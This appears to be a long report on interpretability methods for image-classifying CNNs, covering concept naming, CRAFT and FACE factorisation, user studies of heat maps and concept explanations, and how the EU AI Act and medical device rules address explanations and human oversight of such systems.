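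Methods that treat single channels as concepts need no comparison photographs, but they assume that channels and meanings match one to one. Achtibat and colleagues examined this assumption in a VGG-16 by grouping the channels of a late layer according to how similarly they responded to a set of pictures. One group responded to typewriter keys, laptop keyboards, telephone buttons, round dials and, less obviously, roof shingles. Someone simplifying the description might have merged the whole group into a single "button" concept.

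The group included filter 446 and the round-button and keyboard filters. According to Concept Relevance Propagation, the button and keyboard filters count in opposite directions for "remote control" and "laptop".

| Filter | What its example pictures show | Contribution to "remote control" | Contribution to "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | Round buttons and dials | Positive | Negative |
| 357 | Keyboard layouts | Negative | Positive |
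| 446 | Both round and angular buttons | None or slightly negative | None or slightly negative |

Filter 446 responded to the buttons in both pictures but hardly affected either class. It was highly relevant to a third class, "typewriter keyboard". The filters that looked redundant were helping the network distinguish between similar objects.

A merged "button" concept would have hidden this, because its positive and negative contributions would partly cancel. A developer could have concluded that buttons hardly matter to "laptop", even though the network was using their shape as evidence. Filter 361 in the same kind of network has the opposite problem. It detects watermarks, whiskers and spider's webs, so no single name covers it. Both findings rest on relevance, so switching off each filter in turn would test them more directly.

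The best evidence for naming single channels is still the rotation experiment by Bau and colleagues, who found fewer matching concepts the more thoroughly they mixed the channels. But Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also cite a 2013 study in which Christian Szegedy and others found single channels no easier to interpret than random directions.

They also describe a possible reason why one channel takes part in many concepts. A layer with n channels can have only n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A network could use these to represent more concepts than it has channels. This would cause some interference, because a strong response to one concept would also register as a weak response to several others.

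### Reconstructing the values but not the prediction

Factorisation methods such as CRAFT approximately reconstruct a layer's values from a few concepts, but Bhusal and colleagues, who developed FACE, object that a close reconstruction can still produce a different prediction. Suppose a factorisation of the small network has only one concept, the coat direction (1, 0). Its closest reconstruction of the example image's values, (6, 1), is (6, 0), which loses less than 3 per cent of their squared length. But the class score falls from 8 to 6, below the 7 required for a prediction of "horse".

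Bhusal and colleagues found this in ResNet-34. They started with images that the network classified correctly, replaced one layer's values with CRAFT's reconstruction, and ran the remaining layers. For the class "train", only 40 per cent of the answers were still correct. FACE kept every answer in the classes they tested. It does this by adding a second term to the quantity that the factorisation minimises:

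½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ × KL( h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ) )

A contains the layer's values, UWᵀ is their reconstruction, and h is the rest of the network. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the class probabilities computed from the reconstruction differ from the original ones, and λ is the weight of this term. The table compares the two methods. A higher deletion score is better because it means that removing the most important concepts first reduces accuracy more.

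| Network and images | Divergence, CRAFT | Divergence, FACE | Deletion, CRAFT | Deletion, FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 0.400 | 0.221 | 0.646 | 0.882 |
| ResNet-34, everyday scenes | 0.600 | 0.458 | 0.691 | 0.894 |
| ResNet-34, faces | 0.110 | 0.021 | 0.604 | 0.635 |

Bhusal and colleagues say that FACE has a theoretical guarantee. By a standard inequality, the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities cannot exceed √(2 × KL). From the ResNet-34 figures for ImageNet, this limit is 0.66 for FACE and 0.69 for CRAFT, out of a possible 2. The guarantee is correct, but at these values it permits large changes and barely separates the two methods, so the deletion scores are better evidence for FACE.

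The ImageNet scores cover only ten classes. Akash and colleagues, one of whom also worked on FACE, repeated the comparison on 500. CRAFT preserved 97.6 per cent of predictions and FACE 99.8 per cent, so the result for "train" was unusually bad. Their deletion scores were 0.808 and 0.939. On photographs of the retina, however, FACE scored only slightly higher than CRAFT, at 0.863 against 0.850.

Preserving the prediction also does not guarantee that the concepts are right. In the small network, a reconstruction of (8, 0) gives exactly the original score of 8, but it attributes the watermark's 2 points to the coat. Akash and colleagues have evidence that this problem matters in practice. When the factorisation determined where each concept appears, instead of using locations fixed in advance, it still preserved every prediction, but the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. Two decompositions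 can therefore reproduce a network's predictions equally well but differ greatly in whether their leading concepts are necessary for those predictions. FaCT avoids part of this problem by making the network compute its scores from the concepts.

Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether people can understand FACE's concepts. In one example, CRAFT identified hair as the main concept for "gray hair", while FACE identified facial features. If FACE is right, an assessor needs its less intuitive answer, because a network that judges hair colour by the face will fail on young people with grey hair.

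### Naming a unit from a few pictures

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how well people can tell from pictures what a channel of InceptionV1 responds to. Participants looked at pictures that represented a channel and chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic pictures made by activation maximisation and 92 per cent of the time with ordinary photographs that activated the channel. They also answered faster and more confidently with the photographs. With only one example picture, accuracy fell to 65 per cent for synthetic pictures and 73 per cent for photographs. People who knew about CNNs did no better than people who didn't.

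These figures come from an easy version of the task, in which one of the new photographs activated the channel very strongly and the other very weakly. Participants in this kind of test usually also see the pictures that activate the channel least, which can help them rule out an answer without understanding what the channel detects. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in ResNet-50 by replacing the top pictures with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the channel. Participants still chose correctly in 60 per cent of 2,480 trials. An earlier result of 83 per cent for this network is therefore 23 points above the appropriate baseline, not 33.

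Recognising which pictures activate a channel is also easier than knowing what in the picture does so. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took photographs that strongly activated a channel and made two copies of each, with a square covered in a different place. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more. They were right 60 per cent of the time with no example pictures and only about 67 per cent with synthetic ones. Ordinary photographs worked equally well, and the researchers did about as well as the online participants. An analyst needs this skill to tell a channel that responds to watermarks from one that responds to horses.

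*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found that single channels were no easier to interpret with a bigger model, more training data, a different architecture or a different training method.

People's confidence in their name for a feature is a poor guide to whether the name is right. Colin and colleagues asked people to describe features in their own words and to click where each feature would respond in a new picture. Among six vision transformers, people were most confident about the features of DINOv2, but they located these features least accurately and agreed least about what to call them. The study used sparse autoencoders, which separate mixed channels into cleaner directions, but this had not solved the problem. Nobody has established that the same pattern holds for CNNs.

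Automatically assigned labels also need checking. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) tested labels for 64 units in an InceptionV3 on new photographs from the web. It confirmed a label if at least 80 per cent of photographs of the concept activated the unit, and 32 labels passed. The label "snowy mountain" passed because 95 per cent of photographs of snowy mountains activated its unit, but 53 per cent of other photographs did too. If one photograph in a hundred shows a snowy mountain, about 98 per cent of the photographs that activate this unit show something else. Of the 32 units, 29 responded significantly more strongly to the named concept than to other things, so a higher activation threshold might make them better detectors.

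The score used to check a label can also hide such errors. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* put 19 evaluation methods into one framework and tested whether their scores change when labels are removed from a concept or added to it. Many common scores failed, including those computed only from the inputs with the highest activations. If every top picture for a unit shows a snowy mountain, "outdoor scene" fits them all as well as "snowy mountain" does, and only outdoor pictures that leave the unit inactive can show that the name is too broad.

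### Testing whether the network uses a named concept

Researchers can check naming methods on artificial data, where they know which concepts each image contains. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generate such data for concept bottleneck models and vary the choice of concepts and the quality of the labels, so that they can trace a failure to the architecture or to the data. But knowing what is in an image does not establish what a trained network uses. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes FunnyBirds, a benchmark in which researchers derive the correct answer from the network's own behaviour by altering individual parts of the object in an image and recording how the prediction changes.

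The same idea leads to a test for a named concept in a real product. The assessor writes down the name and the direction in advance, and collects new pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept. For the small network, one such pair is (2, 1, 0, 3), with the watermark, and (1, 2, 0, 3), without it. The layer's values are (6, 1) and (6, 0), and the class scores are 8 and 6, so the network does use the watermark. To find out whether it does so through the named direction, the assessor runs the network on the marked picture but takes the part of the values that lies along this direction from the plain one. With a for the values of the marked picture, a′ for those of the plain one and v for the direction, scaled to length 1, the new values are:

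a + [ (a′ − a) · v ] v

| Direction copied from the plain picture | Layer's values | Class score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 1) | 8 |
| (0, 1), from the comparison with the same horses | (6, 0) | 6 |
| (−3, 1), from the comparison with close-ups | (6.3, 0.9) | 8.1 |

The first vector reproduces the whole effect of removing the watermark. The second slightly raises the score instead of lowering it by 2, so the test shows that the comparison photographs were badly chosen.

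A direction could also pass the test because it encodes other features besides the watermark. To check for this, the assessor should change the coat and leave the watermark unchanged. Brightening both pixels of the left patch equally, from (2, 1) to (3, 2), raises channel A from 6 to 8 and leaves channel B at 1, as it should if B stands for the watermark and not the coat. In a large network, the effects will rarely match this closely, so the assessor also needs to test random directions as a baseline and decide beforehand how much of the effect the named direction must account for.

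Such pairs are easy to produce for a watermark, which software can paste in or paint out. Removing the snow from a mountain or the wrinkles from a face also changes colours and textures, and the network may react to those changes. For concepts like these, the assessor should make the edit in several ways and accept the name only if the results agree.

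## Do explanations help people judge a network?

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person reading it. User studies test whether people judge a network better with an explanation than without one, but judging a network can mean at least four tasks. The table illustrates them with the small network, which outputs "horse" when the class score is 7 or more.

| Task | Question about the small network |
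|---|---|
| Predicting the output | Will it recognise the horse in (1, 2, 0, 3), a picture without a watermark? |
| Spotting an error | It labelled this picture "horse". Is that right? |
| Checking a suspected flaw | Did the watermark affect this prediction? |
| Finding an unknown flaw | Does it rely on anything that it should ignore? |

Success at one task is weak evidence of success at the others. Someone who already suspects watermarks can check a heat map for one in seconds, but a person who has never thought of them may look at the same map and conclude only that the network found the horse.

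### Predicting the output

People who understand a network's rules should be able to predict its answers on new images. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 online participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Most groups also saw heat maps while they studied, but nobody saw any during the test, because a map can reveal the answer without teaching people anything about the network. One control group saw maps computed from the image alone.

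The experiment used three pairs of classes. A network that distinguished huskies from wolves relied on snow or grass in the background. Another sorted leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. A third, ResNet-50, often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky and wolf pair and the fox pair, the network had misclassified half of the images, so knowing the animals did not help people predict its answers. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over the three rounds. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image.

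| Shown while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map unrelated to the network | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradients | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Grad-CAM improved predictions by 21 points for the dogs, but no method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps show which regions the network uses but not what it detects there. For the dogs, the location was enough, because a map that highlights the snow reveals the rule. For the foxes, the highlighted regions of the two species looked much alike. Across all the methods and image sets, the more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes were, the less the maps helped. This explanation is plausible but not established,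 because there were only three image sets and they also differed in other ways.

Maps that scored as more faithful on deletion tests were not more useful. In the two cases where maps helped, the more faithful ones were, if anything, slightly less useful. Colin and colleagues call this alarming for a field that ranks its methods by such tests. But deletion scores depend heavily on what replaces the removed pixels, so the tests may have measured faithfulness badly.

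Schrouff and colleagues tested their combined method on 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners. Each looked at 40 pictures and predicted whether an Inception network would label them "zebra". Those who saw no explanations were right 69 per cent of the time. Those who saw how much concepts such as "striped" mattered to the zebra class in general were right 65 per cent of the time, and those who also saw the concept scores for each picture were right 82 per cent of the time.

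Participants could see the concept scores while they made their predictions, so this result is weaker support for hybrid explanations than it appears. The scores measure how much each concept raised the output for "zebra", so a high score for "striped" nearly reveals the answer. For one picture of a donkey-zebra cross, all the scores were zero and the network's answer was "not zebra". The study therefore shows that people can read the scores, but not that they learned the network's rules.

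The improvement was also smallest on the pictures that the network got wrong, which is where an overseer most needs it. On these 11 pictures, where the network disagreed with what most participants saw, accuracy rose only from 68 to 74 per cent, a change that was not statistically significant. Some participants said they did not know whether a score of zero meant that the network had rejected "zebra" or that the list of concepts was incomplete. Schrouff and colleagues add that questions about individual pictures, many of them unusual, may have been an unfair test of global explanations.

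### Spotting errors

In *HIVE* (2021), nearly 1,000 participants used explanations from Grad-CAM and three networks designed to be interpretable, including ProtoPNet. The explanations led people to trust even incorrect predictions, and did not differ enough between correct and incorrect predictions for people to tell them apart. Clinicians need to make this distinction when they decide whether to accept an individual prediction.

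*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study asked people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, which gives unreliable answers. It also points out that the study hid the similarity values of prototype networks and sorted their prototypes by class, although many such networks do not work that way. These are good reasons to distrust the detailed ratings of ProtoPNet, but they apply less to the results for Grad-CAM, which has no prototypes.

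A large study by Giang Nguyen and others found that heat maps helped people no more than the simpler aid of showing them the most similar training images (cited in Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*).

Explanations can also make people reject correct predictions. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) examined cases in which a concept bottleneck model predicted the right class but misidentified some concepts. With each extra concept error, the odds that participants gave the right answer fell by a factor of 0.72. If 80 per cent answered correctly with no concept errors, about 74 per cent would do so with one error and 67 per cent with two. The errors hardly affected participants who could correct the concepts themselves. The analysis was exploratory, and the difference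 between the two groups was only just significant (p = 0.042), so the finding needs to be replicated.

### Clinicians and heat maps

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared seven attribution methods with outlines radiologists drew on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM generally located disease best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than other radiologists who marked the same images. The gap was largest for small or irregularly shaped abnormalities. A mismatch between the map and the radiologists' outline may mean that the map is wrong or that the network used something other than the disease. Either way, a clinician should not treat the highlighted area as the outline of a lesion.

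The most direct evidence on over-reliance comes from *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with predictions from a standard AI model, and others with predictions from a deliberately biased model that, for example, tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time.

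| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The biased model did far more harm than the standard model did good, and the heat maps did not reliably protect clinicians from it. The difference between −11.3 and −9.1 was not statistically significant. The cases were online exercises. Clinicians may be more careful with real patients, but they would also have less time.

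### Checking a suspected flaw

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether people can tell from an explanation that a network used a particular artefact. They trained two versions of VGG-16, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. Participants saw explanations of predictions for pictures with this border and answered yes or no to whether the border had affected the prediction. Both networks received pictures with borders, so participants could not work out the answer from the presence of a border alone.

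The participants were members of the public recruited online in September 2022, and 25 were assigned at random to each type of explanation. One group saw the hybrid explanation, which combines Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) maps for individual channels with example pictures for each channel. The other groups saw ordinary maps from Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, SHAP or LRP. Guessing would give 50 per cent in both columns of the table.

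| Explanation | Said yes when the border mattered (true positive rate) | Said no when it did not (true negative rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid (CRP with examples) | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People with Integrated Gradients maps said yes about as often when the border was irrelevant (50.3 per cent) as when it mattered (53.7 per cent), so they learned almost nothing from the maps. Grad-CAM was the best of the ordinary methods. CRP uses the same underlying calculation as LRP, which did worse than Grad-CAM, so the advantage of the hybrid explanation seems to come from splitting the map by channel and adding examples. The experiment did not test these two changes separately, so it is unclear whether the examples alone would have been enough.

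The statistics are less certain than they look. Achtibat and colleagues chose the group size so that the differences in accuracy would be significant. If they did this by adding participants until the differences became significant, the p-values are too low. The published margins of error, such as 2.4 points for the 89.1 per cent, also match those for about 175 independent answers, or seven from each of 25 people. Answers from the same person are not independent, so the true margins are probably wider. Even so, the two rates average 81 per cent for the hybrid explanation and 64 per cent for Grad-CAM, a gap that is probably too large to be due to chance.

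The main limitation is that the researchers told participants which artefact to look for by naming the border in the question. With every method, participants were better at detecting the border's influence than at ruling it out, perhaps because the question suggested a yes. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this prior knowledge may have affected the results and recommend testing flaws that nobody has yet explored. Their experiment is good evidence that hybrid explanations help people confirm or dismiss a specific suspicion, but it did not test whether people would have thought of the border themselves.

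Other experiments on known cues have been less encouraging. In Kim and colleagues' study of captions, people given heat maps did about as well as chance. Colin and colleagues describe a study with artificial images in which people tried to identify the features that biased a network. People given concept-based explanations, or altered copies of the images showing what would change the network's answer, did no better than people given no explanation.

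### Why liking an explanation is not understanding it

In the border experiment, Achtibat and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were and how clear they found the explanations. People with Integrated Gradients maps were the most confident, at about 77 per cent, although they did little better than guessing. They and the LRP group also gave the highest marks for clarity. People did best with the hybrid explanation but gave it the lowest marks. A manufacturer that chose between these methods by user preference could easily have picked the worst one.

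Many studies measure only what people think of an explanation. Bhusal and colleagues showed gradient maps for 20 pictures of clothes and everyday objects to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each picture had maps from three networks, and the students rated from 1 to 5 whether the map gave enough information and whether it made them trust the classification.

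| Training of the network | Enough information | Trust | Accuracy, clothes | Accuracy, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial with blurred channels | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.3% | 80.8% |

The students placed the least trust in the network that was most often right on unaltered images. Their greater trust in the adversarially trained networks was partly justified, because those networks were far more accurate on images altered to cause mistakes. But the students rated single maps and had no information about accuracy on either kind of image. Some praised the preferred maps because they "better matched" the object, which is a judgement of plausibility.

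The study did not ask the students to predict an answer, catch a mistake or identify a cue, so it cannot show that they understood any of the networks better. Bhusal and colleagues claim only that people perceive the maps as more sufficient and trustworthy, which does not show that the maps deserve trust.

Other recent studies have similar limits. *LLEXICORP* (2025) asked people to rate written descriptions of a CNN's concepts together with maps of where they appeared. Only 61 per cent agreed with the highlighted areas. Among those who accepted both the description and the location, 89 per cent found the explanation useful. In a user study for *ConEx*, 58 people looked at pictures with one concept highlighted and tried to pick the matching concept from five candidates. Unlike a rating, this task has right and wrong answers, but it tests whether a concept is recognisable, not whether the network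 performs well.

### Finding an unknown flaw

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some of the classifiers relied on a spurious cue that the researchers had planted in the training pictures. The researchers warned one group of participants about possible spurious cues but not the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. The table gives the median rating, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

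| Explanation | Flawed network, no warning | Flawed network, with warning | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV scores rejected the flawed network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective for people without a warning, which is right if the test is whether people reject the network. Even without a warning, however, SmoothGrad and TCAV users rated the flawed network one point below the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated both at 4. The explanations apparently made people hesitate without giving them enough reason to reject the network. An assessor who hesitates may investigate further, but a median rating of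 3 would not stop a product.

The researchers also compared the maps by computer, using networks that estimate bone age from hand X-rays. One network had learned to use a hospital tag. On X-rays with the tag, its maps highlighted the tag and had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to a map of the tag alone. But the maps of a network that ignored the tag still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61, so a developer checking them could easily conclude that a sound network relied on the tag. When the cue was a blurred background instead of a visible mark, all the methods were poor at revealing it, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

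Their result for X-rays without the tag is harder to interpret. They argue that the maps would not alert anyone to the flaw, because the flawed and sound networks produced similar maps. But for three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the scale they use. The differences may be noise, and someone with only one network has no second map to compare. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing how well methods do this. Such a score can show that an explanation contains the necessary information, but it would take a study with people to show that they would notice it.

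Explanations have helped experts find flaws that nobody had planted. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a network used blue padding as evidence for "aeroplane", and Achtibat and colleagues found watermarks in several ImageNet classes. But these experts were using their own methods with no time limit, and nobody knows how many other flaws they missed.

Recent studies have tended to give participants more help. The instructions in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) explain what a shortcut is, using the example of wolves and snow, and ask people to mark the concepts that look irrelevant. For one of the two models, the researchers had already added likely spurious concepts to the list, and picking a bad concept from a list is easier than realising that one exists. *VisionLogic* (2025) has people study explanations and then predict a network's answers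 without them, much as Colin and colleagues did, and also includes a control group. This tests prediction well but does not require anyone to find a flaw. Apparently, no one has yet used newer methods to repeat the comparison between people with and without a warning.

### Consequences for human oversight

The evidence does not support treating a heat map as a safeguard by itself, though manufacturers may be tempted to offer one to help meet the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. To know whether its clinicians catch a network's mistakes, a hospital has to measure how many they catch, with and without the explanation, and how many correct predictions they reject.

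False alarms matter because serious flaws may affect few predictions. Suppose a spurious cue influences 50 of 1,000 predictions, and clinicians do as well as the participants given hybrid explanations in the border experiment. They would identify about 45 of the 50 but also raise about 260 false alarms among the other 950, so only 15 per cent of their alarms would be right. With Grad-CAM, 8 per cent would be right. Clinicians with a minute for each scan would probably soon ignore such alarms, whereas a developer could investigate them in batches.

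The studies suggest that developers should search for flaws before release and tell users about any that remain, with examples, because people make more use of explanations when they know what to look for. A warning that the network sometimes relies on a hospital tag is likely to help a radiologist more than an unexplained heat map. However, the developer can give this warning only after discovering that the network relies on the tag.

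No study described above measures how much explanations help professionals find flaws that nobody has pointed out to them. The hidden-cue experiment outlined earlier for attribution maps could do this if the analysts were professional assessors of such products and some of the networks had no cue. One group would receive heat maps and another hybrid explanations. A third would receive no explanations but have the same amount of time and software for editing pictures and rerunning the network. Without this third group, the experiment could not show whether explanations are better than careful testing.

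Assessors would have to name the cue and demonstrate its effect on new pictures, since a low rating could be a lucky guess. The researchers would also count how often each group reported a cue in a sound network. The study would need about 93 assessors per group, each examining one flawed network, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase in the share of cues found from 30 per cent with testing alone to 50 per cent with explanations. Fewer assessors would be needed if each examined several networks, but the analysis would then have to allow for differences in their skill.

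## What the law asks to be explained

Suppose a manufacturer sells hospitals a CNN that flags chest X-rays showing possible pneumonia. European law requires a file for the assessor, instructions for the hospital, support for the radiologist and, in some circumstances, an explanation for the patient. These rules don't mention heat maps or concept-based explanations. Whether the manufacturer needs such methods depends on a few phrases in the EU AI Act and on how the EU's Court of Justice interprets data protection law. US rules on imaging software are easier to interpret because they mainly require test results.

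### When the AI Act's duties begin

The AI Act applies its strictest product duties to high-risk AI systems, and a system can be high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Annex I lists product laws. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an independent conformity assessment. The X-ray classifier falls under Annex I because software that informs a diagnosis usually needs a notified body's approval under the EU's Medical Device Regulation.

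In July 2026 an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, the regulation sets fixed start dates, whereas the Commission had proposed linking the start to the availability of standards and guidance. The dates below come from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act.

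| Route | Example | Articles 11, 13 and 14 apply from | Right to an explanation (Article 86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III, listed uses | Software that helps to examine asylum applications | 2 December 2027 | Yes, except for critical infrastructure |
| Annex I, regulated products | Chest X-ray classifier sold as a medical device | 2 August 2028 | No |

Systems already on the market when the duties start have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A classifier launched in early 2028 and never redesigned could therefore be exempt. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

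The requirements for medical devices could still change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the device rules, which a European Parliament summary (2025) describes as a way to reduce burdens on manufacturers. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the proposal would move devices to Section B of Annex I, where the high-risk requirements apply only if the Commission adopts a further act to apply them. When members of Parliament considered the same move as part of the Omnibus, the campaign group Health Action International objected in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices would keep the high-risk label but lose any meaningful duties.

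The Omnibus, which the law firm Gleiss Lutz says was agreed on 7 May 2026, kept medical devices in the AI Act's high-risk regime. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that only AI in machinery left that regime. The trade association MedTech Europe then turned to the revision of the device rules to pursue its remaining concerns. On 3 December 2026 Parliament's health committee voted by 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to remove requirements that appear in both the AI Act and the device rules, and asked the Commission to write tailored ones. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the full Parliament was due to vote later that month, before negotiations with the Council.

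Even without that revision, the Commission can limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 for products covered by other rules that protect people equally well. It has to specify these limits by 2 August 2027, a year before the duties apply to medical devices. The manufacturer therefore has to plan for duties that may be reduced before they apply.

### What the assessor, the hospital and the radiologist must receive

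Article 11 requires the manufacturer to write technical documentation before selling the product. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's "general logic", the main design choices, what the system optimises for and "the relevance of the different parameters". Nobody can explain the relevance of each of a CNN's millions of weights, so the manufacturer has to describe them at some higher level, which the Act does not specify. The manufacturer could describe the general logic as "a convolutional network trained on labelled scans to minimise classification errors", or could list what the main channels detect.

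Annex IV requires the manufacturer to describe the test data, procedures and metrics, include signed and dated test reports, and state how accurate the system is for particular groups of people. Under Article 9, the manufacturer must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, and identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks". Because there are published cases of networks that learned source tags or hospital tags, a manufacturer would struggle to argue that such cues were unforeseeable. It therefore has a legal reason to search for them, but can choose the method.

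The method also determines who can search. Annex VII, the Act's procedure for assessment by a notified body, allows the assessor to demand further evidence and tests. But the assessor can get access to the trained network and its parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable means and submitting a reasoned request. Concept analysis and most attribution methods need that access, but behavioural tests need only an interface that accepts images and returns scores. The assessor will therefore usually read the manufacturer's own concept reports, and should ask how the manufacturer checked them.

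Article 13 concerns the deployer, which here is the hospital. The system must be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Among other things, the instructions must give:

- the level of accuracy the hospital can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it;
- performance for specific groups of people, when appropriate;
- "where applicable", the system's capabilities to provide "information that is relevant to explain its output";
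- the human oversight measures, including technical ones that help the hospital interpret the output.

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system in use. The manufacturer must supply the system in a way that enables them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies and override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and to interpret the system's output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available".

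Device manufacturers can put all this in one set of technical documentation, together with what the device rules require. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of questions and answers for the sector, recommends this. *MDCG 2025-6* also treats transparency as contributing to explainability, which is compatible with both main interpretations of Articles 13 and 14.

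### Do these articles require an explanation method?

On a demanding reading, the EU AI Act does require explanations of a network's outputs. A radiologist who sees only "pneumonia, 0.83" can't interpret that output without knowing what the network based it on. If the network is reading a hospital tag, she can't notice the dysfunction either, because each result looks normal. Article 14 explicitly mentions interpretation tools, and Article 13 and Annex IV refer to technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. Under Article 8, compliance must also take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so a manufacturer will find it harder to justify leaving out explanations if competing products come with well-validated ones.

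The permissive reading relies on the qualifications in the text. The item about explaining the output is qualified by "where applicable", Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example, and Article 13 requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency". On this reading, interpreting a score of 0.83 may simply mean knowing that doctors confirmed pneumonia in, say, seven out of ten scans with similar scores. The radiologist can learn this from performance data, and she can learn from the instructions which kinds of scan the network does badly on.

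The permissive reading fits the wording better, since the drafters would hardly have written "where applicable" if they had wanted every high-risk system to explain each output. But both articles require that hospitals and radiologists be able to use and oversee the system. A manufacturer that offers no explanations has to achieve this by other means. Adding heat maps does not achieve it by itself, since the clinicians who saw them in Jabbour's pneumonia experiment still followed a biased model. The instructions would also have to describe the heat maps, including which score they divide and what baseline they use, for the hospital to read them correctly. Device manufacturers do not have to comply with Articles 13 and 14 until August 2028, so regulators have had no occasion to enforce either reading against them.

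### What standards add

Harmonised European standards could settle part of this dispute. A manufacturer that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing these standards at the Commission's request. The draft closest to Articles 13 and 14 is prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

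The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025, but the work has run late. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted exceptional measures to speed up drafting, aiming to have the main standards available by the end of 2026. The first draft to reach public enquiry, prEN 18286, is about quality management, so it covers how a manufacturer organises its work rather than what an explanation has to contain. Because the Omnibus set fixed dates, the duties will now start even if standards are missing. A manufacturer without a standard to follow must describe in detail how it met each requirement.

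Official guidance is also late. The Act required guidelines on which systems are high-risk by 2 February 2026, but Kowalski (2026), a lawyer at DAC Beachcroft, still described them as a draft in August. Guidelines on combining the Act's requirements with those of product laws such as the device rules are due by 1 August 2027.

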